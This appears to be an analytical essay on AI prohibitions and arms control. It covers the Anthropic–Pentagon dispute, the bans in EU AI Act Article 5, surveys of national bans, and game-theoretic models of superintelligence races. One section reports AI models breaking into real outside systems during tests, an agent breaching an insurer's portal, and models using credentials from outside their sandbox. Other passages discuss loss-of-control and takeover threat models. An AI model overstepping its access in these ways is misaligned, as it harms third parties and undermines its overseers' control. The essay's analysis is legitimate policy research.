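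Amodei refused on February 26. In a statement that day, he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them and Anthropic had offered to help improve it. Anthropic therefore wanted to keep Claude out of these weapons until they worked, rather than have the government forswear them forever. Amodei added that, as far as the company knew, neither exclusion had held back the military's use of its models.

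Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said on the same day that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. He said the department asked only to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

By both sides' accounts, the department would have given up nothing at the time by making the promise, but it still fought hard to avoid doing so. Hegseth declared on March 3 that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to force Anthropic to drop the limits. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the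 other as essential.

The courts have split over the punishment. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked one version of the designation, along with orders to federal agencies and contractors to cut ties with the company. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the ruling. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) emphasizes that Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

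### Why refuse a promise that costs nothing?

The department may have wanted to use AI for mass surveillance under another name. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, but Amodei pointed out that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. If the department counts this as ordinary analysis and Anthropic counts it as mass surveillance, both can be sincere, and a promise not to conduct mass surveillance would still require the department to give up something useful. The Atlantic reported in March that the talks broke down partly because the Pentagon wanted to analyze bulk data about Americans.

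A second possible reason, at least for weapons, is to keep the option open. A department that does not want autonomous weapons without human involvement in 2026 may want them in 2030, and its own directive has never banned them.

The department itself stressed a third reason, which has little to do with surveillance or weapons. According to the court, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and its underlying model. Michael also feared that the company might make its software stop working, and he cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The court was not reassured, because the department needs new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes the model's behavior each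 time it trains one.

A contract with another company helps separate these explanations. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline and published parts of it. The contract permits all lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added that, consistent with applicable laws, nobody would intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. So the department accepted written limits, but the government decides the content of most of them. If the department rewrites its policy on autonomous weapons, the limit in the contract changes too.

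This is evidence against a simple version of the forecast. A state may deny wanting a use, lose nothing today by renouncing it, and still refuse to promise if someone else would enforce the promise. But a supplier is an unusual party to such an agreement, since it gives up no weapon in return and can switch off what it sells. An act of Congress banning the same two uses would be a better test, because if the Pentagon objected only to a company's power over it, it would have no reason to oppose the law.

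### What the United States prohibited to itself

The Biden administration had already tried rules of this kind. Its October 2024 framework for AI in national security barred agencies from certain uses. For example, they could not use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics solely from biometric data. They also could not estimate a strike's civilian casualties with AI that lacked rigorous testing and trained oversight, or remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear rule repeated the 2022 pledge.

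Most of these rules required little. Several prohibited only what was already unlawful, such as using AI to "unlawfully suppress" free speech. The word "solely" also let an agency proceed if it had another reason. But the rules did apply to the intelligence agencies, which most other AI rules exempt.

The prohibitions probably no longer restrain anyone. The framework accompanied a memorandum that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for. President Trump revoked that order on taking office in January 2025 and told officials to review everything done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump's order did not cancel the framework by name, but the framework was never a law, and Hegseth's January 2026 standard permits "any lawful use."

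Even at its strongest, the framework prohibited neither of the uses that Anthropic later tried to exclude. It left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's directive, and it allowed agencies to analyze data about millions of Americans if they had a lawful purpose.

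## Economic value: which civilian uses governments ban and which they protect

The European Union's bans on certain uses of AI are law, which makes them harder to drop than an American president's framework. Article 5 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the forbidden practices, and the first bans took effect on February 2, 2025. A company that violates a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its annual turnover, according to AlgorithmWatch (2025).

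The bans apply to companies as well as governments, so their cost includes lost sales. If the forecast holds for civilian AI, the EU will have banned uses that earn little lawful revenue and left alone those that earn a lot.

### What Article 5 bans

*The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (Hogan Lovells, 2024) lists the act's eight original bans. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the act, added two on sexual imagery. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that the two new bans took effect on December 2, 2026. The table's last column is a rough judgment, since few companies publish sales figures for these uses.

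| Banned practice | Main limit on the ban | Lawful revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Applies only if they distort behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Little |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty | Same condition | Little |
| Social scoring | Applies only if the resulting treatment is unjustified or unrelated to where the data came from | Little |
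| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Little |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build a database | Applies only to untargeted scraping | Some |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Medical and safety uses stay legal | Some |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Police may still sort biometric data | Little |
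| Live facial recognition by police in public | Three exceptions for serious cases | Little, but valuable to police |
| Sexual images of real people without their consent | Spares general systems with adequate safeguards | Almost none |
| Child sexual abuse material | Police investigations and safety testing stay legal | None |

Several of these bans leave a large, related industry legal. The ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and the act's preamble says that common, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative. Online advertising earned Meta about $160 billion in 2024. The ban on social scoring does not cover ordinary credit scoring, which banks use to decide whom to lend to. The act classes AI credit scoring as "high-risk", so companies can keep selling it if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

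Article 5's ban on scraping faces threatened an existing business. The American company Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold police the ability to search them. But European privacy regulators had already fined Clearview, €20 million in France in 2022 and €30.5 million in the Netherlands in 2024, so the ban took away little revenue that the company could lawfully have earned in Europe.

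Companies probably lost the most from restrictions on emotion recognition. Employers had bought software that claimed to judge applicants from their faces, though the best-known seller, HireVue, had dropped its facial analysis by early 2021 after criticism. A call center can still use AI to detect anger in a customer's voice, but not in an employee's.

### The bans added in 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia then threatened to block the whole package of amendments unless it included a ban on sexual deepfakes, according to *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A coalition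 of 57 members of the European Parliament had also pressed for a ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

The ban applies to a seller if the system is intended to make such images, or if it foreseeably and repeatably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images. An image generator that can draw a realistic human body can therefore stay on the market as long as its maker takes adequate steps to prevent such images.

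The publication Indicator estimated in 2025 that 85 websites for digitally undressing people in photographs might together earn up to $36 million a year. The EU banned this use of image generation but not the ability itself, which supports a much larger business. The forecast's third premise requires that distinction between a use and an ability.

The same law delayed the rules on high-risk systems. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the rules were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into other products. So legislators added bans where almost no lawful revenue was at stake and delayed costly rules where a great deal was.

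### Exceptions for police, armies and spies

The ban on live facial recognition has the most detailed exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to counter an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, as *Article 5 prohibited AI practices* sets out. Each use needs approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency police can start without it and request it within 24 hours. Using facial recognition to search recorded footage is classed as high-risk rather than banned.

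The act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*), whether an agency or a private contractor runs them. Police who put a face-recognition camera in a railway station need one of the three exceptions, but Article 5 does not apply to an intelligence service that runs the same camera only for national security.

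The exemption rests partly on law, so it does not prove that European governments value these uses too much to give them up. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to its members, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives this division of powers as a reason for leaving out military uses. But the division of powers cannot explain the whole exemption, because the EU's highest court had ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, finds that the detailed exemption, which negotiators settled in the final stages of the talks, contradicts earlier rulings of this kind.

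The police exceptions are better evidence of value, because the EU does have the power to regulate policing. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public. National governments, which run the police, insisted on exceptions and got them. They accepted limits on routine use but kept the technology available for cases in which finding one person quickly matters most.

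### Where China and the United States agree

China's rules have a different purpose but follow a similar pattern. Its 2023 measures on generative AI forbid content that threatens the state or national unity, but they do not apply to companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. Its facial recognition rules, in force since June 2025, forbid facial recognition cameras in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets. Hotels lose little by complying, and the police lose nothing because the rules allow the cameras in public places where public security requires them.

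The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Texas, whose AI law took effect in January 2026, forbids its government agencies to give people social scores, though the agencies were not doing so before the ban. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a federal law overriding them, but he told them to leave state laws on child safety alone.

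Governments agree most widely on banning sexual abuse imagery. The US House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 in April 2025 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. China bans all pornography. More than 60 states, including China and Russia, signed a UN convention on cybercrime in October 2025. It requires members to criminalize child sexual abuse material, though each may exclude images of children who do not exist. The United States did not sign, but it already had a law criminalizing such material.

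Low economic value only partly explains this agreement. Most people find the material abhorrent, and legislators would presumably have banned it even if it had earned far more. But because it earned so little, they faced almost no organized opposition, and no army or police force wanted to make it for its own use.

### Why general-purpose models are regulated

The AI Act sets no limit on how capable a model may be, so developers that follow its rules can keep building stronger models, though some campaigners want governments to halt work on superintelligence. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, and to restrict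 a dangerous model's sale.

Far more money depends on these models than on anything in Article 5. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft add up to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, the four companies spend more in half an hour than the undressing websites are estimated to earn in a year.

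Governments have come to depend on this spending too. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the latest upward revision partly to business investment in AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. That share overstates AI's contribution, because the category is broader than AI and the United States imports much of the equipment. Even so, a president who stopped data center construction would risk a recession.

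On November 19, 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The EU is less hostile to regulation, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union cited the need for innovation and competitiveness to justify parts of their 2026 amendments.

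In the earlier model, a large economic return can protect a capability that both sides fear. Suppose two identical states can each have a general AI model with two uses, civilian work and hacking. Civilian work has a V of 16 and an A of 2, and does not harm the rival. Hacking has a V of 4, an A of 1 and a D of 9. If both states have the AI model, each gains 14 from civilian work and loses 6 through hacking, so each is 8 better off than if neither had it. Both would gain 6 from a ban on hacking alone. But if they could only enforce a ban on the AI model itself, the ban would leave each 8 worse off, so they would refuse it even though both fear the hacking.

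Some chemicals have both military and civilian uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans purposes rather than substances. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but factories still need it to make plastics. The convention permits this use and allows inspectors to check the larger plants. Military and civilian uses of AI are harder to separate because a programmer can switch a model from repairing software to attacking it by typing a different request, and inspectors have no physical material to measure.

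Governments can ban a technology even when it is profitable. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted ozone-damaging chemicals used worldwide in refrigerators, spray cans and air conditioning. But manufacturers expected to sell substitutes, so the ban cost them much less than their full revenue. General-purpose AI has no comparable substitute.

### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

The EU might not be typical of places that do not build the most advanced models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 others, including Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. It draws on the original texts of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, published by July 30, 2026, that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. It records each relevant provision separately and notes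 where a thorough search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results. The paper leaves out military and national security rules, which governments often do not publish.

Of the 127 prohibitions in the texts, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. The United Arab Emirates accounts for 10 of the capability bans, many of them in unenforceable ethics guidelines.

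Schwab and colleagues also concluded that these rules largely could not form the basis of an international agreement on the most dangerous capabilities. Only one prohibition concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. No prohibition specifies the capability level at which it takes effect. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 include no way of detecting a breach.

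This roughly fits the forecast, since companies can still sell a model when one of its uses is banned but might not be able to when a capability is. But a forecast based on revenue alone does not easily explain why there are almost no bans on help with biological weapons. Hardly any lawful business sells instructions for making a pathogen more deadly, so such a ban should cost companies little revenue. Countries may think that their criminal laws already cover such help. They may also fear that a broad ban would catch models that help design vaccines and drugs.

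Schwab and colleagues argue instead that legislators ban what their legal traditions already equip them to ban. Criminal law and online safety rules give legislators a ready way to deal with sexual images, but legislators have no such precedent for an AI system that resists being switched off. Both explanations fit most of the data. Legal tradition better explains why so few bans cover loss of control, which has no lawful market to protect. Nearly three quarters of those bans come from the Emirates. The exceptions that keep advertising and credit scoring legal are better explained by economic value.

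A long law divided into many sections adds more entries to the counts than a short one that forbids the same things. The 20 jurisdictions are also not a random sample. None of them hosts a frontier developer, so they would lose fewer jobs and less tax revenue than the United States by banning a capability, though they could still lose access to foreign models.

### What campaigners want to prohibit

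Campaigners choose which AI uses to ban by how dangerous they are, not by how little states would lose by giving them up. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent people, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviors they would never permit. Its organizers say the same six areas of concern came up at every workshop they held. One of those workshops, the Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025, produced a list of seven. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes the discussions there among 76 experts from 16 countries.

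| Subject | Global Call | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | Separate area | One area with children's safety |
| Children's safety | Separate area | One area with manipulation |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Offensive hacking | Yes | Yes |
| AI control of critical infrastructure | Within hacking | Separate area |
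| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes, with military escalation |
| Human rights and justice | No | Yes, including political surveillance |

The Future Society helped run both projects, so the two lists are not independent. They differ mainly in that only the Athens list has an area for human rights, where much of Article 5 belongs. Schwab and colleagues found that the Athens areas cover 54 percent of the prohibitions in their data and the Global Call's cover 43 percent. Eight of the provisions that fit only the Athens list come from Article 5, including those on scraping faces and on live facial recognition. The strongest AI bans now in force are therefore largely missing from the Global Call's six areas, on which campaigners report agreement.

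The Global Call includes a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring in its separate list of possible red lines, and notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a 2021 recommendation against both. But the recommendation is not binding, and China continued mass surveillance of its citizens after adopting it, so the vote does not show that governments were willing to give up surveillance. Global Partners Digital (2026) also describes broad agreement on limiting biometric mass surveillance, but mainly among international bodies and civil society, which have no police forces that would use it.

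The Future Society reports that participants in Athens worried governments might not restrict even dangerous uses of AI, such as in power grids or water systems, if they thought slower adoption would make their countries poorer. Participants also expected companies and governments to cite national security and the race with China as reasons to avoid limits on the most advanced systems.

### Whether domestic bans are evidence about treaties

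A critic could object that this has little bearing on arms control. When France bans an app that undresses people in photographs, French citizens benefit even if every other country allows it, so France does not need to trust Russia or inspect anything. In the model's terms, the harm falls mostly within A rather than D. A domestic ban is therefore weak evidence of whether a state would give up a weapon that its enemies might keep.

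The objection is largely right, and it also applies when governments refuse to act, since a government may decline to restrict hacking tools at home only because its rivals would keep theirs.

But domestic bans do show what governments think they can do without. Companies can be fined for breaking them, so bans are better evidence than a speech or a vote for a UNESCO recommendation. One can also estimate the revenue at stake before looking at the law, which avoids circular reasoning.

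The AI Act also goes beyond domestic law, since it binds 27 countries that share a court. These countries trade freely with one another and most are military allies, so they had less reason than almost any other group of states to fear that a neighbor would cheat. Even so, they agreed to the bans only with an exemption for their armies and intelligence services.

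## Whether any state would want an advanced AI it could not control

Most of the practices that the EU bans are harmful because the AI does what its owner wants. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might do something else entirely. Some researchers conclude that such an AI would be useless to the state that built it, so states should give it up more readily than almost any other kind of AI. Their argument has four premises:

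1. Nobody knows how to control an AI above some level of ability.
2. A weapon gives its owner no power if the owner cannot direct it.
3. If people lost control of such an AI, the harm would reach the country that built it.
4. Leaders will come to believe the other three premises.

If all four premises are true, superintelligence belongs at the bottom of the ranking, next to automated nuclear launch, and states will forswear it. But American and Chinese companies are openly trying to build it, and neither government has stopped them. Either leaders do not accept the premises, or a state can accept them and still want to build superintelligence.

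### The case that nobody can win

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the greater the military advantage a superintelligence would give, the more likely and more harmful a loss of control would be. Supporters of a race say that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, so the United States must get there before China. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its builder's army if it escaped control. The advantage would also be decisive only if the AI's abilities jumped very quickly, because rivals could otherwise catch up or attack the project in time. A sudden jump would leave engineers almost no time to develop new methods of control, and the race would already have moved many of them from safety work to making the system stronger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely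 a loss of control is overall.

They name two other dangers. A nuclear-armed rival that believed the AI would give its builder a decisive advantage might attack the project before it was finished. Even if the builder kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, published on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so no state would gain from building one, and they call the competition "a race to suicide". They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders want to live. They concede that a reckless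 government might go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of everyone dying. They think those odds are badly wrong but that some leaders may believe them. Yudkowsky and Soares support using military force against a country that kept building.

A third version of the argument needs much less certainty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to make states stop, and note that many experts put the chance around there. Industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

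### Whether control will stay out of reach

Engineers train an AI rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and its behavior emerges from billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Scher and colleagues infer that a superintelligence would be difficult to control, since developers have failed at easier problems. In 2025, users could still get leading models to break their developers' rules, and some models cheated on tasks or lied about their work.

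The failures of 2026 were more serious. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. They discounted signs that the systems were real and continued their tasks. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurer.

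These cases show that developers cannot yet make their models reliably do what they want. But people could still switch the models off, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Developers have also reduced some of this behavior. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A government could reasonably expect further improvement, and could also expect AI to do much of the research on control, as several companies plan.

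Scher and colleagues answer that an AI weak enough to trust may be too weak to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) raise a related worry about AI systems designing their own successors. They think that running this process at full speed would lead to a loss of control by default, because nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking that loss. A method for keeping control could therefore pass every test on weaker systems and still fail when first used on a stronger one.

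Neither side can prove its case in advance. The premise also covers only what engineers know today, so a state that accepts it has a reason to wait but not necessarily to give up superintelligence forever.

### Usefulness that grows until the last step

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could gain military dominance over its rivals if it built a superintelligence and kept control of it, but that if it lost control, the AI might be the victor instead. This supports the second premise for a finished superintelligence, but it does not help a government decide whether to make its current system slightly better.

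Each improvement in AI is useful to a state as long as people can still direct the system. A stronger model finds more flaws in enemy software, plans supplies better and designs cheaper drones. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would pause once tests revealed dangerous abilities such as hacking or operating without supervision, because armed forces want those abilities. The value of AI to a state may therefore rise steadily and then fall sharply once the state can no longer control it, and nobody knows at what level of capability that would happen.

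Suppose that each new generation of models is worth 1 to the state that builds it and has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, in which case the state would lose 90. The expected gain is 0.99 and the expected loss is 0.90, so each generation seems worth building. After twenty generations, the chance that at least one has escaped is about 18 percent, although no government ever had to decide whether to accept a risk that large. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a state could build something it would never have chosen to build in one step.

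People might also lose control of AI without any system escaping. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing one decision after another to AI because rivals that did so were faster. Each step would look sensible at the time, but eventually no one could switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or the country's defenses.

The third premise, that the harm would reach the builder, is hard to dispute for an AI that threatened all of humanity, but it is less true of smaller failures. The OpenAI agent's breach in June affected Australia, and the test models broke into other organizations' systems. Accidents that mostly hurt outsiders add to D, the harm from a rival's capability, but add little to A, the owner's own expected losses. A builder could therefore have many such accidents without learning that the last one would harm it too.

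### What changes when a rival is building too

Now suppose that two states could each try to build a superintelligence, instead of one state deciding alone as in the argument so far. Control fails with probability p, in which case both states lose L, whichever one caused the failure. If control holds, the builder gains W and the other state loses M.

If the rival abstains, a state that builds can expect (1 − p) × W − p × L. This is positive only if

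p < W / (W + L)

With W = 10 and L = 90, building is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 10 percent. A leader who put that chance at 20 percent would not build, as the argument implies.

If the rival builds anyway, abstaining no longer protects the state from L. Suppose for now that a second project adds no risk. The state then faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it joins, so its choice matters only if control holds. In that case, joining gives the state a chance of winning W, while staying out means losing M for certain. Joining is therefore better at any p below 1, even if the state thinks disaster is 99 percent likely.

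With M = 10, p = 20 percent and equal chances of winning, the results for a state are:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This state abstains | 0 | −26 |
| This state builds | −10 | −18 |

Both states do best if both abstain, but each would rather build if the other builds. This is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would want to build even if it were sure that the other would not. The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when leaders think the risk is low. At p = 5 percent, a state that builds alone gains 5, but if both build, each ends up at −4.5.

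A second project probably adds risk, because each side has to hurry. In the example, a state expects to lose 26 by staying out and 90 times the total risk of disaster by joining, since the chances of winning 10 and losing 10 cancel out. Joining is therefore worse than staying out if it raises the total risk from 20 percent to more than about 29 percent. If two projects each had an independent 20 percent chance of causing disaster, the total risk would be 36 percent, and a state would do better to stay out even if its rival built. Whether the states face a dilemma thus depends on how much risk the second project adds, which nobody has measured.

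The model also shows how much a state has to trust its rival. With no added risk, a state should abstain only if it is sufficiently confident that the other will too:

| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed that the rival will abstain |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 percent |
| 12 percent | 81 percent |
| 20 percent | 44 percent |
| 40 percent | 17 percent |

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence ban could work with far from perfect inspections, because a state that feared the technology would have little reason to cheat. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. With those payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it is more than about 11 percent confident that the other will too. Leaders who are more afraid can therefore accept a less reliable agreement.

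Mutual restraint depends on both leaders being afraid. If one thinks the risk is 5 percent, that leader will build regardless of what the other does. The other, who thinks it is 20 percent, will then want to build too, unless joining adds too much danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each of five states independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that building was safe, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of them did. American and Soviet leaders reached opposite decisions about biological weapons, though neither could fully control them.

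### How bad it would be to come second

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds a superintelligence despite knowing the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A government that cared only about its own survival would choose the 10 percent risk. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries need an agreement, which in this example would have to reduce the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 percent.

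The result in that example depends heavily on how bad defeat is judged to be compared with extinction. In the model above, if M equals L, a state joins at any risk short of certainty, even if its own project adds to the danger. If M is zero, it stops joining once the total risk passes 24 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

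They contrast this with the first atomic test. Some scientists on the project worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. For a state whose rival abstains, that limit implies that L is about 333,000 times W. Almost no expert now thinks a superintelligence project could be safe enough to meet Compton's limit.

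Fear of coming second may also be exaggerated. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A country could not test a plan to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, a state that came second could still deter an invasion, and M would be much smaller than supporters of a race assume. W would shrink too, which would make building alone less attractive.

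### Three models that disagree about fear

The best-known earlier model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In this model, each team has a level of skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that no disaster follows. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between them.

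Suppose that all teams know each other's skill, and that the best team leads by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ, its chance of winning safely, is greater than (1 − e) × s, its expected payoff from losing, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ / e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. Disaster is most likely when the lead is small and enmity is high. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

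Surprisingly, the danger in the model grows when teams know more about each other's progress, because a leader who knows that its rival is close will cut more corners. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite. She thinks states are most likely to misjudge each other when they cannot see each other's progress, so a quick and visible race might be safer than a slow and secret one. They may both be right about different kinds of information. Inspectors who confirm that nobody is building make an agreement safer, but news that a rival is one month behind may not.

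No team in *Racing to the Precipice* can decide to stay out, and a disaster is never worse for it than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop both restrictions. Their states can pause, and a catastrophe can cost a state more than defeat. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. This gives four possible outcomes:

- Both states pause, because racing is too dangerous whatever the other does.
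- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but would race if they did not.
- The leading state pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

The model with two identical states does not include the last outcome. A country that is ahead may feel able to stop, while its rival sees the pause as its only chance to win. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can also help, because a state that doubts it could win has less reason to take the risk. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are still limited but becoming more favorable.

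The finance scholar David Tan is much more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He argues that when a catastrophe would hit both sides equally, the harm counts as much against waiting as against building, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A worse catastrophe therefore gives more projects an expected loss without making states less willing to start them. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational states build despite an expected loss, and this region grows with the size of the catastrophe. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not work as warnings, because the winner still takes everything.

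Tan's cancellation is the same as in the right-hand column of the model above, where the rival builds anyway. He describes a race that has already begun, whereas a RAND study by Lisa Abraham and colleagues looks at states that can still choose whether to start one. It finds that restraint can be stable once the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, because fear of losing control cannot stop a state that is certain its rival will continue, but it can make both states willing to stop together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a government that assumes its rival will race regardless may be helping to bring that about.

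Tan proposes making the builder liable for harm and having the winner share the prize. Sharing also helps in the assurance game. If it cut both W and M from 10 to 5, a state that put the risk at 20 percent would need 22 percent confidence in its rival instead of 44. But states would have to trust the winner to share after the race, when nobody could force it to.

### Whether leaders are becoming more afraid

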